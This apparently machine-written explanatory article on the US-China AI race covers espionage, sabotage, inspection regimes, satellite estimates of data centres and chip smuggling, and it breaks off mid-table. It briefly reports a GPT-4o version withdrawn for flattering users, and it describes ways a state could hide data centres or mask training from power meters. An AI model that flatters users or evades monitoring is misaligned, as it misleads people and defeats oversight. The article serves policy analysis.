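# Unilateral and joint information gathering and disruption in an AI arms race

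## The AI race and four ways to watch or disrupt a rival

An AI arms race is a competition between states to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, in the belief that the leader will gain military and economic power over the others. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. Companies rather than governments build the leading systems, and they need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

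Talk of an AI race intensified over about two years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a new language model in January 2025, the leader of the Senate Democrats said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares this alarm with the original Sputnik alarm of 1957. In November 2026 President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that America led the world in "superintelligence" and would oppose any global regulation of it. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should not be "a solo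 performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built. But in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so when he claims a lead in superintelligence, he means a lead in AI. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, a report from the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV, points out that the new term does not mean machines have overtaken people.

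Strategists care about the strict meaning because of how such AI might arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done by AI systems without human researchers, with each generation building the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that fast research converts so directly into power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one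 another.

It is also unclear whether the two countries are running the same race. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese sprint "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it were in a sprint. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing along other lines, partly because of industry constraints and partly because Beijing's policy directs them elsewhere. RAND (2026), an American research institute, compares the contest to a pentathlon in which reaching AGI is one of five events, alongside others such as military use and adoption across the economy. Even so,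 Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

### Three ways the race could go wrong

An AI race can do harm without armed conflict. Making an AI system safe takes time and money, and a developer that fears losing can save both by testing less. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, found signs of this among American companies in 2025. Outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in writing that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage concedes that safety teams have become faster with practice. But if that fully explained the shorter testing, companies would be fixing more of the known faults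 before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

Governments could take the same shortcuts with higher stakes. Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who think losing to a rival is unbearable would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI.

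Some people draw the opposite lesson and want to race first, so that the leader can slow down later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can pace themselves only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. A few conversations are weak evidence, but the policies Qian describes also imply that a larger lead is always better. If no lead ever counts as large enough, the planned slowdown would never begin.

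The race could also end in a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be too strong later. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means of attacking an AI programme.

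Because war harms both sides, two states should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. They may fail because a rising state cannot bind itself to keep a promise that will be easy to break once it is stronger, so its rival has no reason to trust it. This is called the commitment problem. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take the point from the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a shift in power can cause bargaining to fail even when both sides have complete information.

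In a simple example, two states want something worth 100 to whoever holds it in the years ahead. If they fight today, the declining state wins with a probability of 60 per cent, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 to the declining state (0.6 × 100 − 10) and 30 to its rising rival (0.4 × 100 − 10), so both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 to 40. But the rival is about to make a breakthrough, after which the declining state would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning and war would be worth nothing to it (0.1 × 100 − 10). The rival could then abandon the split, because the declining state would gain nothing by fighting back. The declining state expects this and attacks now, since war today is worth 50 and waiting would leave it with next to nothing, even though both sides preferred the split to war.

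That calculation depends heavily on the cost of war. If the cost rose from 10 to 60, as it might with nuclear weapons, fighting today would also have no value.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why America would struggle to reassure a rival if it pulled ahead. First, an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break its promise, because the damage to its reputation would be small compared with the gain. Second, governments change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may want more once dominance is within reach. As possible remedies, Patell and Guest consider costly signals and steps that would make it very hard or impossible for America to threaten a rival's survival later. They admit that reassurance is difficult if the rival is certain that AI will give America a decisive advantage and that America will use it to destroy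 other states. Reassurance is easier if the rival doubts either of these.

Estimates of the likelihood of such an attack vary. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and the RAND analyst Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, approaches the question through a list of variables that shape the risk of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that an attack would happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again if it could plainly see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

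Fearon would lower the odds further. He holds that AGI will not let anyone disarm a nuclear power or invade one safely. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its adversaries', yet its nuclear forces still deter an invasion. If he is right, a state can survive falling behind in AI, and a preventive war would be a blunder. Mueller's reply, in effect, is that leaders act on what they believe, and a leader who expects a rival to become invincible may attack even if the expectation is wrong. The risk therefore seems to depend more on what leaders in the two capitals believe than on what AI can do, so anything that changes those beliefs, including better information, could change the risk.

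States that cannot rely on promises usually fall back on deterrence. Deterrence by denial means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, for instance by hardening data centres against missiles, hiding them, or keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes the weaknesses of each. Denial is expensive in advance, and an attacker can still choose whichever weak point remains. Punishment requires knowing whom to punish, which is hard after a covert cyberattack. A state that threatens to wreck any bid for superintelligence is also using deterrence by denial, since it is trying to deter the bid by denying its rival the prize.

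Preparations for deterrence can lead to the third danger, that a state misreads its rival. Forces that one government builds for retaliation look to the other like forces for attack. Robert Jervis described the general pattern, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. When one state takes a step to make itself safer, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and each side can end up more afraid than before even though nobody wanted a fight. The dilemma is worst when other states cannot tell defensive steps from offensive ones.

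In her own chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers AI a bad case of this because there are no missiles to count, and the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies may also follow different timelines and incentives from their government's, so a rival could mistake a commercial decision for a national one.

Even the published evidence can support different conclusions. According to Stanford AI Index figures reported by VOV, the best American model was only about 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Qian uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead and concludes that China is nowhere close to catching up. A government could choose either index to suit its fears. Qian thinks observers rate China more highly than either index does, because they mistake resources for capabilities. For example, people cite the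 fact that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States as proof that it will win. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and what holds China back is a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

### The two-by-two table

A government worried about a rival's AI programme would like to know what is happening inside it, and may also want to be able to stop it. It can pursue either aim alone or by agreement with the rival, which gives four tools. All four appear in one sentence in section 4.2 of *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks and colleagues list what would stabilise the standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

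| | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Espionage | Verification |
| Disruption | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

The four cells use the paper's terms. Espionage here stands for all unilateral information gathering, including satellite observation and the reading of open sources as well as spying and hacking. Verification, or joint information gathering, means learning about each other's work through agreed methods such as declarations, inspections and monitoring devices. Sabotage, or unilateral disruption, ranges from covertly tampering with a model's training to an air strike. Joint disruption means stopping a project through a mechanism or decision that the rivals agreed on beforehand, and a joint off-switch is one form of it. Section 4.2 explains espionage, sabotage and inspection at some length, but not how a joint off-switch, the term in the bottom right-hand cell, would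 work.

Some ways of calming a rival fall outside the table because they involve neither watching nor stopping anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay responding to the case for MAIM, argues that great powers should rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest discuss similar measures, such as public promises and legal limits on a government's own use of AI. The table is still relevant, because a rival that hears a promise of restraint will want a way to check it.

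### When is a measure joint?

Hendrycks and colleagues call the right-hand column "multilateral" and reserve "joint" for the off-switches. "Multilateral" is easy to misunderstand because diplomats use it for dealings among several states. In that sense, five allies spying on China together would be multilateral, while an inspection deal between Washington and Beijing would be only bilateral. Whether a measure calms a rival depends on whether that rival takes part, regardless of how many states do.

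Three questions help to settle that: whether the watched state consents, who sees the information, and who decides to act. A state that consents can prepare for the visit and has less reason to treat the visitors as enemies. When both sides see the same evidence, the watched state can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. If one side alone decides whether to act, the other still lives under a threat, even if the inspections are cooperative.

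When allies pool their spying on a third state, the spying is still unilateral and belongs in the left-hand column, because the state they watch has not agreed to it. That state doesn't see the intelligence and has no say in what the allies do with it. If they mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project, it may never learn that it had a mistake to correct.

Allies who jointly bomb a site also fail the tests for joint disruption. Even if they shared their intelligence, debated the attack for months and voted on it, the attack would still be unilateral because the target country took no part. That country might well find a coalition more frightening than a lone attacker. Force could count as joint disruption only if the target country had itself signed an agreement that allowed force after a breach and specified who would judge whether a breach had happened.

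Inspection under threat of attack is plausible, but harder to classify as unilateral or joint. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections from their rivals. A state that gives in to such a demand has consented in a sense, since it knows that inspectors are coming and can bargain over what they see. But the inspectors may report to only one side, and the state that made the threat still decides alone whether to carry it out. This arrangement seems best classified as joint information gathering backed by the threat of unilateral disruption. Coerced consent is also fragile, because a state that comes to expect an attack despite the inspections has a strong reason to hide what it can.

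The last case is a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that let anyone with enough compute run it. This is unilateral because no agreement requires it, even though the developer consents and the whole world can see the result. The developer chooses what to release, may keep a stronger model in reserve and can stop publishing at any time, and its government may have had no part in the decision. A rival that downloads the weights is reading an open source, so the download belongs in the espionage cell even though it is legal. Kreps, writing in Kreps and colleagues, says that open weights give everyone a shared technical baseline, support independent audits and can signal restraint. She also warns that a state that reveals its work while its rival conceals its own may end up at a disadvantage. An agreement binding both sides would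 address that risk, but one developer's decision to publish doesn't bind the rival.

These distinctions leave open whether joint measures work better. Allied espionage might prevent more wars than a weak inspection treaty. But measures taken by a coalition without the rival cannot provide the reassurance that depends on the rival's participation.

### What counts as success

Competition in AI has benefits, and few of the strategists in this debate want to end it. Their aim is to make it less destabilising, with fewer attacks on AI programmes, less corner-cutting on safety, and fewer false alarms. A false alarm occurs when a state mistakes harmless activity for a breakout, which is a rush past an agreed or tacit limit before others can stop it.

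Attacks carry very different risks, so simply counting them would be misleading. One missile strike on a data centre could raise the risk of war more than a dozen cyber intrusions. The three outcomes are also hard to observe. Successful covert sabotage may look like an ordinary technical fault, and governments seldom disclose false alarms. Corner-cutting is easier to observe, for example in how much time companies allow for outside testing.

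The aims can conflict. Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that openness about a programme may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. An inspector who confirms that a building is harmless also learns where it is and what is in it. Similarly, an AI industry that a rival could cripple is reassuring to that rival but also a tempting target. Red lines are the activities that a state says, or lets others infer, will trigger its response. A precise red line prevents misunderstandings, but it also lets the rival know exactly how far it can safely go, when a vaguer threat might have kept it well away.

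Kreps and Brundage disagree about speed for much the same reason. Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments have to guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more visible race could mean fewer false alarms. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being visible, and a fast race in secret would be bad by both accounts. She assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through things like published test results and the scale of computing, but the editors of Kreps and colleagues ask whether competitive pressure might make that openness less likely.

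Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy have no motive for a preventive attack, but also little motive to guard against losing control of it. Persuading them that the danger is real may make them take safety more seriously, or it may make them see a rival's data centres as targets. A government cannot easily control which effect this has on its rival.

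No single score can rank the tools against these aims, so a gain on one has to be weighed against any loss on the others. A few measures look good on nearly all of them. Mueller's clearest example is the ability to identify who carried out a covert attack, which makes retaliatory threats more believable and threatens nobody who has not attacked. He says much the same of spare capacity that lets an AI industry recover from damage, though companies may resist paying for it.

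## Unilateral information gathering: spies, satellites and open sources

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Its chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits around the building or on the roof, where commercial satellites can photograph it. A government that has no agreement with its rival can also use customs records, published research, informants and hacked networks. These sources reveal buildings and chips much better than they reveal algorithms, unreleased models and intentions, which matter most to a state worried about a breakout.

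### What satellites show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, publishes its estimates of data centres and the methods behind them. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts count the cooling units and use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply the two figures and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which gives the power available to the computers. To convert power to compute, they also need to know which chips are inside, which they usually have to infer from the owner's recent purchases. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

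The method works well when the analysts identify the equipment correctly. For a Google site in Omaha, it gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausibly high for a building of that size. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

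Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimates that a Huawei complex at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 MW of power for its computers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The images are detailed enough to track Horinger building by building. In March 2026 analysts saw what looked like water vapour above some cooling towers at Building 1 but none at Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so they concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. In May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so they counted it as operational. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article about the estimate, reports that the cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet in use,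 implied a capacity of 286 MW. It gives two cross-checks, the substation's capacity of 304 MW and the backup generators' 230 MW.

That is impressive for outsiders, but some of the precision came from information other than satellite images. Huawei had announced the site, so Epoch was measuring a known data centre, which is easier than finding a secret one. Epoch also inferred the chip types partly from Huawei's sales. A half-empty hall may look much like a full one from above, so Epoch assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the area.

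Coverage elsewhere is patchier. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database included 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch's data, shows 86 sites, only three of them Chinese, and attributes the imbalance to what open sources can confirm. In the United States, analysts can often compare an image with an air-quality permit that lists every backup generator. Even there, FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check. Governments have spies and better satellites than Epoch can hire, but how much more they see is secret.

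Even analysts who know a site's exact size may not know what its computers are doing. DeepSeek, for example, is reportedly planning a very large data centre at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. One public clue was a job advertisement for an engineer there, as Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported. A satellite image of the finished buildings would probably not show whether DeepSeek was training new models there or running existing ones for users, which engineers call inference. Outsiders' information about the purpose comes from people familiar with the plans, who say that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips for inference and has no current plan to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). DeepSeek could later decide to train models there without changing the building.

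A detailed record of electricity use would help detect large training runs, because thousands of chips work in step during them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect such training at a site whose operator had declared only inference. Most disguises failed, and the ones that worked made training slower or less efficient. Measuring how much computing took place is harder. As *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains, the power a site draws depends on the number of operations and the energy each one takes. Twice as many operations at half the energy each would look the same on the meter, so a cheat could hide secret work by running it in a faster number format. Satellites cannot supply such readings, so a spy agency would have to hack or tap a meter, or the two states would have to agree to install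 one.

### Could a state hide a data centre?

A small data centre could almost certainly be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how a data centre's outward signs fade as it gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside | If nobody tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Mostly detectable |
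| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign |

Electricity records have the same weakness. They reveal a 10 MW site that runs day and night, but a 0.1 MW site does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A foreign agency would also have to obtain the records without the utility's help.

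The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open-source test, in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. A secret copy of Horinger would fall within that range, although they think a site at the top of the range would be difficult to hide.

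*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Once running, such a site might stay completely hidden. But large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, and satellites watching fabrication yards and cable-laying ships would have a good chance of spotting the construction or repairs. An underground site is much easier to maintain, and a state could pass off the digging as mining.

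Power is another difficulty for the builder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of detection methods, puts the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW. Investigators could look for that much demand on a power grid. But the catalogue also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate as much, so a determined state might do without the grid.

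None of these studies estimates how long a secret data centre would go undetected, and there seems to be no published estimate from 2025 or 2026. Horinger, a site that nobody hid, offers a rough comparison. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so a watcher would have had about 20 months' notice. Disguised construction would give less notice, and moving chips into an existing factory might give hardly any.

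### Following the chips

Investigators can also trace AI chips, since only a few companies can make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. They expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips, if each matched an H100, would make a cluster about 12 times the size of Horinger.

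Smuggling makes the count less certain, especially for China. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI draws on press investigations and American prosecutions for evidence of the trade, and customs records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap suggests that goods were diverted, but it can't be used to identify who has them now. American officials have also hidden location trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, but the trackers cover only shipments already under investigation.

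Independent estimates of China's total compute sometimes agree. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked backwards from demand for AI and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's estimate, made without either analyst seeing the other's number, was almost the same, but ChinaTalk admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Even an accurate total would not show how the chips are used. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know this without something like "Know Your Customer" rules, which would make suppliers check who their customers are.

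### Papers, people and networks

DeepSeek's R1, which prompted talk of a Sputnik moment in January 2025, needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. A government that had counted every Chinese chip could still have missed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses the episode and quotes an article in The Cipher Brief, a publication on intelligence. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them, and The Cipher Brief concluded that the intelligence agencies had not done enough research to warn them. That seems a fair inference, although policymakers can also be surprised after ignoring a warning.

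A rival can learn about a company's work by testing its published models and reading any accompanying paper, which may explain how the company trained them. Published models are much less useful as early warning, because the company has finished the work by the time it releases them.

To learn about unreleased work and plans, a state needs someone on the inside. Such a source could provide material like the leaked DeepSeek transcript, in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, compares Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's GB300. A satellite image would be little help with that comparison. But insiders can be mistaken or boastful, and a rival can plant a leak. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* therefore checked the transcript's main claims against technical papers, supply-chain data and its own engineering estimates.

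*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. AI should make technical spying cheap, but it will also flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. The CIA has an interest in this conclusion because it runs human sources. Still, a source who witnessed events firsthand does seem more valuable when anyone can forge a convincing document.

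Arnold thinks that China's leading AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. If so, China knows more about the American programme than America knows about the Chinese one, except where Chinese companies publish their models.

Breaking into a company's network could reveal more than any other method, including training code, internal test results and the weights themselves. American companies did not seem well protected against this in 2025. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at top AI companies and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. Gladstone warned that weaknesses in existing data centres could doom a national superintelligence project from the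 start, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and Arnold agreed, though he saw some signs of improvement. These are expert judgements from 2025 rather than results of a public test, so they don't settle whether a leading company could keep out a determined state now.

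### Arnold's objection to deterrence by sabotage

Arnold's larger argument is about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the standoff built on threats of sabotage. Arnold doubts that either country would know when to carry out its threat. MAIM relies heavily on watching compute, chips and data centres, but the decisive advance could be a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data. It could also come too quickly for the rival to understand what was happening. AI development is spread over at least a dozen companies in the United States alone, many with several sites. A state that fears sabotage also has strong reasons to hide its progress or lie about it.

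He describes two mistakes that could follow. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence, and sabotages the project, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. In the second, American spies overlook a powerful new architecture and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, because a government that thinks overlooking a rival's project would be fatal will be tempted to act on thin evidence. Its rival can foresee this and may strike first to avoid being attacked by mistake.

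Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make conflict more likely, but blame both on the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on and misread each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM improves the situation by adding talks about red lines, agreed ways of checking, and graduated responses that start with milder steps.

They are right that MAIM doesn't cause the poor visibility, since abandoning it would not make a hidden algorithm any easier to find. But Arnold's objection holds whatever the cause, because a doctrine under which states act on what they see requires better information than one under which they wait. The ladder is a better answer, because a mistaken warning or a minor disruption does less harm than a mistaken air strike. However, it only works if states have time to climb it, and Arnold's worry about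 speed is that they may not.

### How often would an alarm be right?

An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has secretly begun an intelligence recursion, leaving AI research to AI systems. If a recursion has begun, the government's intelligence services have an 80 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If none has begun, they have a 10 per cent chance of raising it by mistake.

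Now imagine 1,000 situations like this. In 100 of them the recursion is real, and the services catch 80. In the other 900 nothing is going on, but they raise 90 false alarms. Only 80 of the 170 alarms are right, or 47 per cent:

0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.47

A minister told that the system catches 80 per cent of recursions could easily assume that an alarm is 80 per cent likely to be right. If the minister ordered an attack on that basis, it would be slightly more likely than not to hit a harmless project.

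Better detection alone would hardly help. If the services caught every recursion but raised as many false alarms as before, an alarm would be right only 53 per cent of the time. Reducing false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent instead would raise that figure to 90 per cent. Waiting for a second source with the same error rates as the first would raise it to 88 per cent, but both sources would detect a real recursion in only 64 per cent of cases. The calculation for two sources assumes that they make mistakes independently. Two satellites observing the same cooling towers could be wrong for the same reason, whereas a satellite and an informant probably wouldn't be.

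The result also depends on what the government believed to begin with. If it had put the chance of a recursion at 30 per cent, it would have judged the same alarm 77 per cent likely to be right. Two governments could look at identical evidence and reach different decisions because one already thought a recursion more likely. Repeated checks add to the danger of a false alarm. If each monthly check had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, an innocent rival would have a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one in a year.

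The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example. Of the 830 situations without an alarm, only 20 involve a recursion, which is about 2 per cent. But this figure assumes that the services have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a recursion. A rival that is good at hiding would lower that chance without their knowing, and they would go on treating the absence of an alarm as reliable.

### Spying to warn and spying to steal

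A state that wants warning of a dangerous project only needs to know whether one exists and roughly how far it has got. A thief wants whatever would help to build a competing system, such as chip designs, training methods or model weights. The same agent or hacked account can often serve both aims, and the victim rarely learns which one the spy had in mind.

In January 2026, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was found guilty on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to Splice Today. Stolen company secrets may help a competitor catch up, but a government can't necessarily learn from them whether the company is about to start a recursion.

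In distillation, a developer copies a rival's model without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to World Prime Post's *US-China Intelligence War 2026*. Anthropic has urged policymakers to disrupt Chinese efforts to distill American models and to tighten controls on chips. It sells such models, so it has a commercial as well as a strategic reason to object. Distillation is nearly worthless as a source of warning, because it works on models that outsiders can already use.

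Stolen weights are more valuable. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that they embody hundreds of millions of dollars of investment and that a thief can easily use them. But they take up terabytes, which makes them easier to defend than most secrets. A thief who got them could measure exactly what the model can do, and so would also gain some warning, though only about that model and not its successor.

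A country that is behind in AI might be less likely to launch a preventive attack if it can become competitive again through theft. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. Better security at American companies could therefore make some rivals more dangerous.

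Theft is unlikely to calm the leader. It may respond by working faster to restore its lead and by hiding more, which would make honest warning harder to obtain. The follower can speed up too, because it can build on the stolen work instead of repeating it. Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028, and fears that a close race with China would be destabilising.

Stealing model weights seems unlikely to reassure a follower that is mainly short of compute. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Stolen weights would give China a better model but not the chips to run as many copies of it, and fast recursive self-improvement could soon make the stolen model obsolete. The distillation dispute has already led to demands for tighter controls, which suggests that the leader reacts quickly,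 while any calming effect on Beijing is much harder to see.

### When looking resembles preparing to attack

An intruder who can copy files from a company's network can often change or delete them too, so a company that detects a break-in cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has analysed how this confusion could grow as states use machine learning to defend their networks. An attacker has to know the particular flaws of such a defence to fool it, so it has a reason to break in long before any attack, perhaps while engineers are still developing the system. It might even plant a flaw. The defender has a similar reason to break into the attacker's network, to learn which tricks to prepare for. Either side may regard the other's intrusion as a serious threat whatever the motive, because the intruder could use what it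 learns to defeat the victim's defence, and the victim cannot simply patch the flaw.

CSET describes its forecast as speculative, and it concerns cyber defence, not AI companies, but much of the reasoning carries over. If an American agency entered a Chinese company's computing cluster only to check whether a recursion had begun, it would also have found a way in that it could later use to corrupt a training run. If China already expected sabotage, its engineers would have little reason to believe the intrusion was innocent. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

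Satellite images and customs records carry much less of this risk, because collecting them gives no means of damaging a model. But they reveal little about what the computers are doing, which is what matters most in a crisis. The best way for a state to correct a false alarm may therefore be to break into its rival's systems, even though this would alarm the rival.

CSET recommends conducting offensive operations cautiously and communicating with adversaries to make intentions clear. This advice is hard to follow in espionage, because a government that says it was only gathering information must admit that it broke in, and it would say the same thing if it were preparing an attack.

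## Joint information gathering: declarations, inspections and monitoring devices

Rivals that agree to monitor each other can clear up a false alarm without breaking into each other's networks. But the monitored state has time to prepare, so inspectors need methods that work even if the host is cheating.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement that such methods might support. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing, and failing to declare one would be a breach. Both countries could keep building more capable AI, but each would get warning of the other's biggest projects. A jointly governed secretariat would compare data-centre records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match.

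### How to check a limit on training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared computing jobs are what the operator claims, that they obey the agreed rules, that known data centres run no undeclared jobs, and that no large data centre is missing from the declaration. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so smaller projects would escape oversight.

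Some of the methods are ready and others exist only as proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. The table combines some of those ratings with other research from 2025 and 2026.

| Step | Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
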